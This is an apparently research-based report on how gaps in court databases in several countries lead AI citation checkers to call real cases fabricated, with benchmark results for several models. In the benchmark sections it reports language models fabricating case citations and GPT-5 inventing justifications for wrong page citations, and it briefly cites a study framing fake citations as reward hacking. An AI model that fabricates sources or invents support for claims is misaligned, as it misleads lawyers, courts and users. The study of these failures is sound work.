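The Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII) covers every Canadian jurisdiction and most court opinions, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* They argue that Canadian courts can reasonably expect even people without a lawyer to check whether a case exists. An Ontario tribunal expected "a simple search on CanLII" from those who cite cases to it. The Provincial Court of British Columbia, in its *Guidance on using AI to prepare for court*, likewise tells people to look up any judgment an AI system mentions and read it themselves, and recommends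 CanLII for the search.

Canada's CanLII website is free and nearly complete, so if a recent appeals court judgment is not there, it probably does not exist. Absence from the site is weaker evidence against a decision from the 1980s or an oral ruling that nobody wrote down.

A person can check a Canadian citation more easily than software can, because CanLII does not allow automated access by AI agents. Liu and colleagues say this makes it impossible for open-source citation checkers to use the database. A verifier could still extract the citations from a Canadian brief and give the list to a person to check. It should not report a case as missing from CanLII if it never had permission to search there.

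In the Supreme Court of British Columbia in November 2024, CanLII also sued Caseway AI, a Vancouver start-up that sells an AI legal assistant, over automated copying. According to BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII and AI startup Caseway settle copyright dispute*, CanLII alleged that Caseway had built a business on a bulk download of CanLII's database. The claim rested on copyright and CanLII's terms of use, according to Goodmans IP's *CanLII and Caseway Reportedly Settle AI Copyright Dispute* (2026).

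Caseway's chief executive, Alistair Vigier, replied that the company was already avoiding CanLII's data and that he had never seen or accepted the terms. Law360's *CanLII sues AI-based legal research platform for alleged data scraping* also reports his argument that the lawsuit conflicted with CanLII's purpose of giving open access to the law. Avoiding the data now does not show that Caseway never copied it, and not having accepted the terms would not defeat a copyright claim. His third point is stronger as a policy argument, because the public loses something if no independent tool may check citations against the judgments, even if people can read every one.

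CanLII and Caseway AI settled their copyright suit in March 2026 on confidential terms, as Jacqueline So reported in *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI* (2026). The case therefore produced no ruling on how far a free legal database can restrict AI companies.

### England and Wales

The National Archives, the UK government's official archive, launched Find Case Law on April 19, 2022. Courts and tribunals have sent it their judgments directly since then, and it has gathered earlier ones from sources such as BAILII, an older free database. According to the National Archives' *Courts and coverage*, Find Case Law does not routinely receive judgments from the Crown Court, the County Court or the Magistrates' Courts, which hear most criminal trials and everyday civil disputes.

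The National Archives' *County Court* page lists only 171 documents from 2019 to 2026. A verifier that searched there for an ordinary County Court ruling on a debt or an eviction would almost certainly find nothing, whether or not the ruling existed.

Coverage of the senior courts is much better but still incomplete. An analysis described by Local Government Lawyer compared the judgments listed by courts over a year with those that appeared on Find Case Law. About 63% appeared on the day of judgment and another 16% within about a month, leaving around one in five missing. Coverage was 97% for the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal and 85% for the Administrative Court in London, which hears challenges to government decisions.

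A verifier that searches on the day a court gives judgment will miss more than a third of the judgments it might expect to find. Repeating the search a month later would find some of them, so a verifier should not treat a failed search for a very recent judgment as final.

Software can easily identify a judgment once it is in the UK National Archives' collection. The programming interface described in *National Archives Find Case Law* provides judgments as structured text, with separate fields for the court, date, parties, judges and neutral citation. English courts have issued neutral citations since 2001.

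The licence lets anyone read, copy and quote the judgments for free, including in commercial products. The National Archives' *When you need permission* requires a further licence for "computational analysis", which covers any bulk search by software, text mining across many judgments and AI training. Downloading one judgment at a time is exempt, so a lawyer checking a single citation does not need the further licence. A company that trains a verifier on the collection does need it, and anyone running a tool that automatically checks every citation in thousands of briefs probably does too.

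The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0* says search engines also need separate permission to index the judgments. A verifier that relies on general web search could therefore miss a judgment that anyone can open on Find Case Law.

Applying for a licence is free. By April 2025 the National Archives had granted 34 standard licences and six for research and development, and had refused only one application, according to its *Find case law licenses*. The standard licence lasts five years. Licence holders include LexisNexis, several universities and start-ups that build AI research tools.

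The one refusal concerned a tool that would have used published judgments to give the public a yes-or-no answer on whether a person had a record of serious crime. The National Archives explained in *Transactional and R&D licences* that a "no" would not have been conclusive because the collection is incomplete. For the same reason, a verifier that treats a case missing from Find Case Law as fabricated can be wrong.

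Hoadley, Conroy and Nemsic (2023), in *Mission Possible! Free Access to Case Law and The National Archives*, argued that the service might not provide the full body of case law that it could or should, and that the public should pay for guaranteed access. All three worked at Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that later appeared among the licence holders.

### Germany

German courts have a duty to publish decisions that are worth publishing. The Federal Administrative Court derived this duty from the constitution in 1997 and applied it to lower courts as well. The court did not settle which decisions are worth publishing, and in practice the judges decide. Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit's *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026), a report by a working group of Germany's freedom of information commissioners, reports that few decisions reach the public.

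The report's main figures come from the data team of the broadcaster SWR. For 2023 and 2024, the team counted how many judgments of regional, administrative and higher courts were in official state databases. The share ranged from 1.5% in Rhineland-Palatinate to 5.6% in Bavaria. The level of court made a bigger difference than the state:

- The higher regional courts, which hear civil and criminal appeals, published 8.2% of their judgments.
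- The higher administrative courts published 67.3%.
- Individual first-instance courts ranged from nothing to 25.7%.

Germany's highest federal courts publish every decision that gives reasons, apart from a few categories such as secret matters. It is therefore easy to check a claim about how the top civil court interprets a statute, but usually not one about a regional court's ruling.

Other estimates are lower. *Open Data in der Rechtswissenschaft* (Hamann, 2020) estimates that German courts published 0.25% of all their decisions in 1971 and 0.53% in 2017. For criminal judgments by first-instance courts in 2015 and 2016, the share was 0.028%, or about one in 3,600. *Veröffentlichung von (automatisch) anonymisierten Gerichtsentscheidungen* (Keuchen, 2025) gives an average of 2.3%.

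The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things, but the overall picture is the same. SWR left out the local courts, which decide huge numbers of small cases. Some states do not know how many decisions their courts issue. Including procedural orders, such as those ending a withdrawn lawsuit, lowers the percentage of decisions published, though these orders contain little law.

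A large collection of decisions can seem more complete than it is. North Rhine-Westphalia's database held 210,406 decisions in February 2026 and gains 8,000 to 9,000 a year. A search of that many decisions can return a full page of results, which a verifier could easily mistake for good coverage.

A subscription helps less than it does in the United States. Hamann took his 2017 figure from official statistics and a search of juris, a commercial legal database, so the low rate is not limited to free websites. According to Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit, commercial publishers generally do not get early or exclusive access to decisions. They mainly add editorial work and better search.

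Courts also publish decisions because someone asks for them, and this is the main reason in some states. Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed in 2017 that courts may give out anonymised copies of civil decisions even if they do not consider the decisions worth publishing. To get a copy of a criminal decision, a private person must show a legitimate interest. Requesting a copy helps only people who already know the decision exists, as with the *Ates* order in Florida.

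German officials offer a reasonable defense of the low publication rate. They argue that most first-instance rulings apply settled law and that publishing more of them would make the leading decisions harder to find. The first argument has some force for a verifier, since general rules come from statutes and the federal courts. But the Federal Administrative Court had already rejected it as a complete answer in 1997. The court held that applying a familiar rule to new facts can itself develop the law, and that publication should depend on what readers need to know, not on whether the judge found the answer obvious.

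Germany's federal government is testing a portal, NeuRIS, that will offer federal court decisions as open data. It will include only selected decisions from some state courts, so it will not close the largest gap, which is in state court decisions. *Open Data in der Justiz* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, notes that local regulations are also scattered, and some appear only in printed gazettes.

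### China

Before the 2010s, people who were not parties to a Chinese case could rarely obtain the judgment. In 2014 the Supreme People's Court ordered courts to post most of their decisions on a single website, China Judgements Online. The site had more than 141 million decisions by June 2023, according to *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (Liebman, Stern et al., 2023). Lawyers began using earlier cases in their arguments, and companies built search tools on the data.

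China's website of court decisions was never complete. The rules exclude state secrets, family cases, civil cases settled through mediation and a catch-all category of "other cases not suitable for publication". Between 2014 and 2017, courts published 41% of first-instance civil cases, 56% of administrative cases (mostly disputes between citizens and the government) and 67% of criminal cases. Even so, China published a far larger share of its trial court decisions than Germany.

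Cases then began to disappear from the website. Liebman and colleagues ran the same searches in August 2020 and July 2021 for cases decided from 2013 to 2018. Between the two searches, the number of criminal cases fell by 633,153, or about 9%, and the number of administrative cases fell by 109,194, or about 5%. These numbers should not fall if the website only adds cases, so the drop is strong evidence of deletion.

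The researchers had downloaded 42 million cases before the deletions, so they could also identify which kinds of criminal case had been removed. They found that a few sensitive cases could lead to the removal of a whole category of crime, even when most of its cases were routine. A search for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", an offense sometimes used against peaceful dissidents, returned tens of thousands of cases in May 2020 and none in February 2022.

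ChinaFile cites a media report of a much larger removal, in which officials took down at least 11 million cases in early 2021 as part of a "migration", and adds that some may have returned. Many probably did return or were from years outside 2013 to 2018, since the total for that period was only about 530,000 lower in July 2021 than the summer before.

The deletions left most older criminal cases in place. By comparing the June 2022 holdings with official court statistics, one can estimate that about 72% of first-instance criminal cases from 2014 to 2017 were still online. For a verifier, the larger change was that courts posted far fewer new decisions:

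| Type of case | Decided in 2019 | Decided in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 14,403,929 | 4,939,104 | −66% |
| Criminal | 1,484,669 | 177,350 | −88% |
| Administrative | 556,353 | 854 | −99.8% |

These numbers were available in October 2023, by which time courts would normally have posted nearly all their 2022 decisions. A verifier could have found plenty of evidence about how citizens fared when they sued the government in 2019, but hardly any for 2022.

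In December 2023 a leaked document showed that China's Supreme People's Court had told courts to upload all their judgments to an internal database, as Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* reported. If the courts complied, judges can search decisions that the public cannot.

Automated access also became harder. Since September 2020, users have had to register with a phone number and their real name. The website shows at most 600 results per search, limits daily downloads and reportedly blocks scraping. Many commercial copies went offline in 2021, and some that stayed online removed identifiers, namely case numbers and the names of courts and judges.

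Missing Chinese decisions also matter abroad. In 2022 the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization about Chinese orders that stopped companies from pursuing patent and other intellectual property claims in foreign courts, and noted that decisions granting such orders did not seem to be available on the website. A verifier relying on the website could have marked the EU's account as unsupported, even though the missing decisions were part of the complaint.

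### How a lookup can fail on a real decision

A verifier built for American citations looks for party names, a volume and a page. Many foreign citations have none of these. For example, the German working group's report correctly dates an order of the Federal Constitutional Court, file number 1 BvR 857/15, to September 14, 2015, but a later passage gives the date as September 14, 2025.

A verifier that has only the second version cannot search by party name, because German courts generally remove names before publishing decisions. It also cannot use a reporter lookup, because the citation has no volume, page or neutral citation. It can search the court's website for the file number and date, but a search that requires both will fail because the date is wrong.

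The verifier can find the order by dropping the date and searching for the file number. The "15" at the end of the number also shows that the case began in 2015. The correct verdict is that the decision is real but the date contains a typing error. A verifier that stopped after the first search would have produced a false positive.

The file number identifies the case here because the citation also names the court. Different German courts can use identical file numbers, so without the court's name the verifier might open the wrong case. Anonymised names make that mistake harder to notice, since two unrelated judgments may both describe a dispute between "A" and "B".

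Software has to recognize the text in a scanned copy before anyone can search it. If the software reads 857 as 867, a search for the correct file number will miss the decision even though it is in the collection. A verifier can reduce this risk by also searching for the date or a distinctive phrase from the decision.

Some decisions have not been scanned at all. Many courts in Nigeria, for example, still work largely on paper. Once someone scans these rulings, text recognition can introduce errors.

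Transliteration can make a case number ambiguous. Chinese case numbers mark a criminal appeal with the characters 刑终 and an administrative appeal with 行终, but both are written *xing zhong* in the Latin alphabet. A verifier that receives a case number from an English-language article may therefore be unable to determine which kind of appeal it refers to, and a search in Latin letters may match nothing in a database of Chinese text. The verifier should try both versions in Chinese characters before it reports a failure.

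India's Supreme Court and high courts work mainly in English, while many trial courts use the language of their state, such as Hindi, Tamil or Bengali. The same surname can appear in English as Chaudhary, Choudhury or Chowdhury. An exact-spelling name search can therefore miss a case when it moves from a trial court to an appeal, much as the American checker failed to match "Dep't" with "Department". Neutral citations, which India's Supreme Court began issuing in 2023, avoid this problem but do not help with older cases or trial rulings that lack them.

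### Privacy and the case for publishing less

Judgments contain details that people would rather keep private, such as illnesses, debts and family conflicts. A criminal judgment may name someone whose conviction is later overturned, or someone who has served a sentence and wants to start again. When judgments were kept on paper in a courthouse, few people read them. Now an employer can search for an applicant's name, and Liebman and colleagues cite a report that a Chinese litigant lost a job offer this way.

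The usual compromise is to publish the decision without the names. According to Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit, checking a long German judgment twice can take up to about three hours, so publishing another 10,000 judgments could require as much as 30,000 hours. Removing names may not be enough if the facts identify the person, but removing too many facts can make the decision impossible to understand.

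Anonymisation mistakes by courts can also expose the free databases that republish decisions to lawsuits. After a German court failed to anonymise a decision properly, the person concerned sued Openjur, a free, donation-funded database that had republished it. heise online's *Anonymization error* reports that the Hamburg Regional Court held Openjur not liable, at least because it had republished the decision for journalistic purposes. A company that stores judgments to train a verifier might not be able to rely on that reason.

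Readers can learn the law without learning who was involved, which is the best reply to the privacy objection. In its 1997 ruling, the Federal Administrative Court compared publishing judgments to announcing new statutes, because judgments show what the statutes mean in practice. People need judgments to know their rights, to criticize the courts and to ask parliament to change the law. Almost none of this requires the name of a tenant or a patient. Since anonymising decisions is a reasonable way to protect privacy, privacy is a poor reason to withhold 95% of them.

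The cost objection is harder to dismiss. Courts in North Rhine-Westphalia have used special anonymisation software since March 2023, and Baden-Württemberg and Hesse have developed an AI tool that went into regular use in December 2025, so far only for civil cases. Officials in Berlin, Hamburg and Rhineland-Palatinate are skeptical, partly because of earlier trials. They say the software saves too little time because a person still has to check the whole text. A German reform commission wants a statutory duty to publish civil decisions but considers reliable anonymisation software indispensable for it. Having the software ready before the duty takes effect seems right, since courts without the staff or software to comply would either publish late or disclose personal data.

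Some campaigners object to anonymity itself. Reitmaier (2015), in *Practicing Open Data*, wants German courts to publish the names of guilty parties, especially in cases of foreign bribery. Her argument is strong for companies, which have no private life to protect and whose customers and investors have good reason to know, but weaker for a minor employee convicted years ago.

Privacy explains only part of China's retreat from publishing court decisions. New laws on data security and personal information took effect in 2021, and courts sometimes remove a judgment at a litigant's request. But privacy does not explain why judgments in whole categories of politically sensitive crime disappeared. Removal on request can also favor people with money or influence. Some Chinese firms advertise that they can get judgments taken down for a fee, and a court in Hubei described how removing a judgment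 had rescued a company whose credit had suffered.

China's rules require courts that withhold a decision to post the case number and the reason. Liebman and colleagues found only one provincial high court, in Jilin, that had done so consistently. Such a list protects privacy while letting a verifier confirm that a case exists and that the court has withheld the text. The verifier could then answer "cannot tell" on what the judgment says, instead of treating the decision as fabricated.

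## How often does an AI citation checker fail to find a real case?

About one in ten case citations in a collection of federal appeals briefs had no match on CourtListener, the free archive behind many citation checkers. When AI agents checked some of these unmatched citations, they wrongly reported 11% to 66% of them as fabricated, depending on the system.

Both figures come from Liu and colleagues. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for state courts or trial filings, where the rate is probably higher.

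### One citation in ten

Liu and colleagues used CourtListener, an open archive, to download 323 briefs filed in the federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021. CourtListener's lookup service extracted 27,949 distinct case citations from the briefs and found no match for 2,854 (10.2%). Most of the unmatched citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which an open archive often cannot link to its own copy of a decision.

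That is roughly nine failed lookups per brief. Dividing by the 245 briefs in the final benchmark gives 11.6, which is too high because the researchers counted the failed lookups before discarding any briefs.

The 10.2% share is much smaller than the 27% of appeals decisions that McAlister found missing from the commercial databases. But she counted decisions, and most decisions are never cited in a brief. Lawyers mainly cite published precedents, which CourtListener covers almost completely. They also cannot cite a ruling they never found, so we can infer little from the 10.2% about rulings that the subscription services also lacked, such as *Jones v. Gelb*.

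Liu and colleagues treat the unmatched citations as real because lawyers filed the briefs before AI drafting was common. That is sensible, but lawyers make typing errors. One brief cites "715 F. Supp. 270 (D.R.I. 2010)", a case the researchers could not find on Westlaw. The first series of the *Federal Supplement* ended in 1998, so the lawyer probably left out "2d". Some of the 2,854 failures may be typing errors like this one rather than gaps in the archive.

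### How the benchmark was built

The benchmark, LePhantomCite (short for "Legal Phantom Citation"), has 1,300 entries. A thousand are excerpts from the briefs, and the researchers inserted errors into half of these. The other 300 come from an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues and are statements by older language models about what a real case decided. Liu and colleagues checked those statements on Westlaw and found that only 42 were correct.

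They made the errors in the excerpts as follows:

- For a non-existent citation, they combined an invented reporter with random numbers, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183".
- For a wrong case name, they swapped in the name or the reporter citation of another real case.
- For a wrong pincite, they substituted an earlier page of the same decision.
- For an altered quotation, they replaced a word or two with synonyms, so that a dispute that "falls within" an exception "resides within" it.
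- For an unsupported proposition, they had a language model rewrite the rule, for example by reversing who bears the burden of proof.

The researchers never altered a citation that CourtListener could not find, so every such citation in the LePhantomCite benchmark is presumed genuine. A checker that automatically trusted them all would have made no false accusations. The fake citations are also easier to spot than many real-world fabrications because their reporters do not exist, and CourtListener's lookup has a separate code for an unknown reporter. The benchmark therefore does not test the hardest decision that missing law creates, which is telling a fabricated Westlaw number from a real one that CourtListener cannot match.

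### How the agents search, and what they catch

Liu and colleagues tested five language models on 390 of the entries. All five used the same agent software, which let them look up citations, search CourtListener by keyword, search the web, open opinions and search within them. Each agent was instructed to try the citation lookup first, then a broader CourtListener search, and then the web. Once the agent had opened an opinion, it searched the text for the quoted words and read the surrounding passage to check the rule.

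GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and spent 37% of them searching inside opinions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, spent 15% of its steps on such searches and nearly half on citation lookups. This helps explain why GPT-5 was much better at catching false quotations and unsupported claims, which a citation lookup cannot reveal.

The researchers also tested Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model and its own connection to CourtListener. In the table, precision is the share of flagged passages that contained an error, and recall is the share of errors the system flagged.

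| System | Precision | Recall | Real but unlocated citations flagged | Web searches as share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 10.9% | Not reported |
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 40.9% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 3.4% |

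GPT-5 found the most errors, but about three in five of its flags were wrong. About three in four of Claude Code's flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. Claude Code scored 68.8% on F1, which combines precision and recall, and GPT-5 scored 55.0%. Without search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors and 36.9% of its flags were right, so the tools mainly helped it find more errors.

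Precision would probably be lower on ordinary briefs by careful lawyers. The benchmark puts errors in half of its brief excerpts, and when errors are rarer, a larger share of a checker's flags are false alarms.

Missing cases caused only a small part of GPT-5's false positives. Liu and colleagues do not give the total, but their precision and recall figures imply roughly 385 false positives, of which 33, or about 9%, were real citations that CourtListener could not match. They write that such citations account for a substantial share of the false positives from weaker models, but the same rough calculation puts the share at about 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, their main example.

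Failure to find a real case accounted for nearly a quarter of Claude Code's wrong flags, or 14 of about 62. The share is approximate because a single citation can lead to several flagged passages. Still, it suggests that missing law will make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes as checkers get better at everything else.

### What happened to 132 real citations

The test entries contained 132 correct citations for which the CourtListener lookup returned nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 87 of them fabricated, GPT-5 called 33, and Claude Code called 14. The researchers report Claude Code's rate as 10.9%, so they apparently scored it on 128 citations.

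GPT-5 verified 40 of the citations through other sources and left 33 pending because the evidence was inconclusive. It never checked about 15 others, typically because they had an unusual format or cited a body other than a court, such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The published counts do not account for 11 more.

One of the citations GPT-5 verified was a brief's citation to *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 ruling by a federal trial court in South Carolina, as "2006 WL 644442". The lookup returned a 404. GPT-5 then searched the web for the case name, docket number and Westlaw number, and found a federal court document from Pennsylvania that cited *Walters* by the same Westlaw number. It also connected the case to a docket on CourtListener. A Google Scholar search found nothing, but GPT-5 correctly treated that as normal for an unpublished trial ruling.

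The docket and a later citation were good evidence that *Walters* exists and that its Westlaw number is right. They would not have been enough to check a detailed claim about the court's reasoning, which requires the opinion itself.

Claude Code usually tried to find the opinion from its content. This can work well for an identifier gap, where CourtListener has the decision but not its Westlaw or Lexis number. Liu and colleagues point out that this method does not verify the number. If a lawyer attached the wrong Westlaw number to a real case, Claude Code could read the right opinion and miss the mistake.

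They say the systems differ because weaker models treat a case's absence from CourtListener as evidence of fabrication, while stronger ones look elsewhere. That fits the results for GPT-5 and Claude Code but not for Qwen3-8B, which had the lowest recall of any system yet flagged fewer of the unlocated citations than Gemini 2.5 Flash or the larger Qwen model. Qwen3-8B also missed 42% of the fake citations, so more careful checking does not explain its lower number of flags.

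Web search use correlates more closely with the results. The two models that flagged the most real citations as fabricated used it for less than 4% of their actions, while GPT-5 used it for 8.3%. Five models are too few to prove a cause, but a developer could easily test this by requiring a web search before the agent may call a citation fabricated.

Missing cases can also cause a checker to overlook errors. GPT-5 often repeated failed searches, and it made an identical citation lookup more than once in 39.7% of test runs. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of runs. Of the missed errors that Liu and colleagues examined, 36.7% occurred because the agent ran out of steps. An agent that keeps searching for a real case missing from the archive may therefore have no steps left to check a fabricated one in the same excerpt.

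### Why wrong page numbers get through

The agents could not check some pincites because 19.9% of the retrieved opinions lacked usable text or page numbers. They had instructions not to report these pincites as wrong, which avoids false positives but means they will miss some incorrect page citations.

No system was reliable on pincites. GPT-5 caught 52.8% of the wrong ones and Qwen3.6-27B caught 50.9%, while none of the others did better than 26.4%. Claude Code caught 3.6%, though it used a different prompt and a different connection to CourtListener.

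Liu and colleagues say these results occurred because page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw and Lexis. That can only partly explain the results, because about four in five of the retrieved opinions had both text and page numbers. In a blog post based on an earlier version of the study, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong pincites, and they blamed a lack of access to information, not the model's ability. They do not explain why the figure has since nearly tripled, but the increase suggests that the publishers' control of page numbers was not the only obstacle.

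Even when a model is given the cited page, it can fail to detect that the page does not support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this without requiring models to search for the source. The study took real citations from court opinions and briefs, left some unchanged, and altered others to point to a different case or a different page of the same case. For citations to a particular page, each model received the passage containing the citation and the text of the cited page, and had to decide whether the page supported the passage.

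The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of these page errors in opinions and 77.0% in briefs. The briefs figure is the closest comparison to its 52.8% in LePhantomCite, and suggests that supplying the right page would help GPT-5 a good deal but still leave many errors undetected. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different briefs and changed the page numbers in different ways.

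In one of Verma's examples, the passage says that statements "must be analyzed in context" and cites page 364 of a case about Donald Trump's casino bonds. The altered version cites page 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and wrongly claimed that the page "explicitly says" something similar about context.

GPT-5 invented a justification of this sort for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. Among the misses where the passage contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search would have caught most of those errors with almost no computation, so a verifier should not rely on a language model to judge quotations.

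Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to check for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it covered the right topic. GPT-5 then caught 68.8% of wrong pages in court opinions, up from 55.5%, but it also rejected 16.9% of valid citations, up from 11.6%. Every other model showed the same trade-off. Some apparent misses may have been correct, because a replacement page can support the claim by chance. Legal analysts agreed with the study's labels in 84% to 88% of the cases they reviewed.

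### Does a database lookup solve the problem of fake citations?

Verma concludes that "Database lookup largely solves the fake citation problem" and that checking whether a real case supports the claim is harder. The study provides good evidence that this check is hard. It does not test the conclusion about lookup, because every citation in it leads to a real case whose text the models received.

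By Free Law Project's count, CourtListener has nearly all published decisions with a standard reporter citation, so if a search for a citation like "997 F.2d 762" finds nothing, a likely explanation is that the citation was fabricated or mistyped. The checker also has to compare the case names. LePhantomCite supports this view, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught every non-existent citation and every mismatched name, though its fakes were easy to spot.

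It is also largely right for a lawyer who can look up a Westlaw number in Westlaw itself.

A free checker that has only a Westlaw or Lexis number can't conclude from a failed lookup that a case is fake, because the lookup rejects many real citations too. A tool that reported every failed lookup as a fabrication would have wrongly accused lawyers of fabricating about one in ten of the distinct citations in these appeals briefs. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much like such a tool, so it caught all the fakes but did badly on the 132 real citations.

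### Does the 10% figure apply to other filings?

The rate is probably higher for trial filings than for appellate briefs, which rely heavily on published precedents. A trial lawyer arguing about discovery or a judge's usual practice may have only unpublished trial rulings to cite, often by a Westlaw or Lexis number.

The failure rate may also be higher for newer briefs, which cite more cases from the years after CourtListener's Harvard scans end. Free Law Project's new scanning project should narrow that gap.

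The 10.2% rate counts each distinct citation once, which probably overstates how often a checker would fail to find a case. A landmark case cited in 50 briefs counts the same as an unpublished ruling cited in one. CourtListener is more likely to have the landmark case, so the failure rate should be lower when repeat citations are counted.

The briefs are also not a random sample, because they came from CourtListener's own collection. Prominent lawsuits are probably overrepresented there, but it is hard to say whether that raises or lowers the rate.

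The most important unknown is how many of the 2,854 decisions were missing from CourtListener, because Liu and colleagues do not separate these document gaps from identifier gaps. GPT-5 succeeded with 40 of the 132 test citations, so at least 30% had left some trace online, though sometimes only a docket or a later opinion that cited the case.

Searching CourtListener for each of the 2,854 decisions by party name, court and date would show whether the archive already has them. If it has most of them, a list matching Westlaw numbers to docket numbers would fix most of the failures. If not, someone would have to obtain the missing decisions.

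### Do newer models cite more obscure cases?

The briefs predate AI drafting, and language models may choose different cases than lawyers do. To study this, Liu and colleagues gave 92 prompts to eight models, each the default for free ChatGPT users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They wrote the prompts by working backwards from real court filings that contained fabricated citations. One prompt asks for an objection to a judge's recommendation that a woman pay court fees she says she cannot afford.

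The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases. The fabrication rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase.

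These figures show that progress was not steady. They are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, since all eight models are older and came from ChatGPT's free tier. The rates would also have been higher if the researchers had counted real cases that did not support the claim.

Newer models also cited less famous cases. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the GPT-4o model with the lowest median. Newer models also included more citations per document, so each draft takes longer to check even if the share of fabricated citations stays the same.

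Liu and colleagues argue that the niche cases newer models cite are more likely to be missing from public databases. This is plausible, but they do not measure it. A case with 105 later citations is not obscure, and CourtListener almost certainly has it if it appears in a published reporter. The risk of missing a real case grows mainly when models start citing unpublished and trial court rulings. A better test would count how many of the 8,000 citations were real Westlaw or Lexis numbers that CourtListener could not match.

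### Other courts and other checkers

A checker probably fails to find real cases more often in state filings than in federal appeals briefs if the state filings cite trial rulings, many of which never leave the local court's records. If they cite only published state appeals decisions, the failure rate could be very low. An average for all state courts would therefore hide large differences between types of claim.

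No one has compared commercial checkers on the same test. LawNext's review of LawDroid's checker found the same problem with Westlaw numbers, but it covered only one brief, which is too few to estimate a rate. Checkers with full access to Westlaw or Lexis should do much better on that publisher's own numbers, although McAlister's work shows that those databases have gaps too.

A checker can also fail to confirm a real source because its search stops working properly. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked language models 900 questions about federal case law, science and medicine, then had a separate language model search the web to judge whether the cited sources existed. The judge's searches became less reliable during the study and it began failing to confirm real works, so Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds. This kind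 of failure is harder to notice than a gap in an archive, because the same checker may have found the same source a week earlier.

Measuring the rate for federal trial filings would not be difficult. A researcher could take briefs filed before 2022 from the RECAP Archive, run them through CourtListener's lookup and check a sample of the failures on Westlaw. State trial filings would take much more work because the researcher would first have to collect them from hundreds of county systems.

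## How far can missing records distort a measured hallucination rate?

Researchers can count failed lookups to estimate a hallucination rate, the share of a model's citations that it apparently made up. In a Ukrainian study, missing records accounted for almost all of that rate. Four language models seemed to invent 15% to 21% of their statute citations when researchers checked the citations against a small collection of court records. When they checked the same answers against a much larger collection, the rate was between 0.1% and 1.1%.

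Ovcharov (2026) first published the higher rates in *Citation Grounding* as a finding about the models. He later revised the paper, renamed it *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* and withdrew that interpretation. The "oracle" is the collection used to decide whether a citation counts as real.

### Ukraine's court register

Both collections came from Ukraine's Unified State Register of Court Decisions, which opened on June 1, 2006. The law requires courts to publish every decision there within five days. By May 2026, Ovcharov had copies of 101.4 million records, 99.3% of them with the full text (*Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph*, 2026).

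He called this the complete register, but three months later *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) reported 134 million decisions. Ukrainian courts issue fewer than nine million decisions a year, so most of the extra 33 million were probably older ones missing from the May copy.

The register also has gaps. The government closed it completely in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion. It reopened in 2023, but the court administration removed more than a million decisions to anonymise them, according to *Аналіз ризиків законопроєкту № 7033-д щодо обмеження доступу до судових рішень* (2024) by the human rights group ZMINA. ZMINA considers the removal unlawful and wrote that some of the decisions were still hidden. SUD.UA's *Рада може переглянути порядок доступу до реєстру судових рішень* reports that the register's operator has also blocked 60,080 decisions on investigators' orders.

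A bill in parliament would delay access to rulings on searches and property seizures by a year. Its supporters say that Russia has used the register of court rulings to direct its fire. Critics say that someone who was out during a search could not learn the grounds for it in time to complain. A committee put the bill on hold in June 2026, according to SUD.UA's *Court rulings may be closed in the registry for a year* (2026).

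These removals affect only about 1% of the register, far too little to explain the change in the measured hallucination rate. But they are concentrated in particular subjects, so they could eliminate most of the evidence about one provision, as China's deletions did for one offense.

### What the score measures

American briefs rely heavily on earlier cases, while Ukrainian courts mostly cite articles of the country's legal codes. Ovcharov's software extracted these citations and built a citation graph, a network that links each decision to the provisions it cites. A provision counts as real if at least one collected decision cites it. The score, called citation grounding (CG), is a simple fraction:

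CG = statute citations found in the graph ÷ all statute citations in the answer

If an answer cites ten articles and the graph contains eight of them, the answer scores 0.8. A model's overall score is the average of its answers' scores, and Ovcharov originally treated 1 minus this average as the hallucination rate.

An article can be in force for years without any court citing it, so even a complete set of court decisions would lack some real law. A high score also doesn't show that an article supports the answer or was in force on the relevant date. The paper defines separate measures for relevance and date but never calculates them.

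### The same answers with two snapshots

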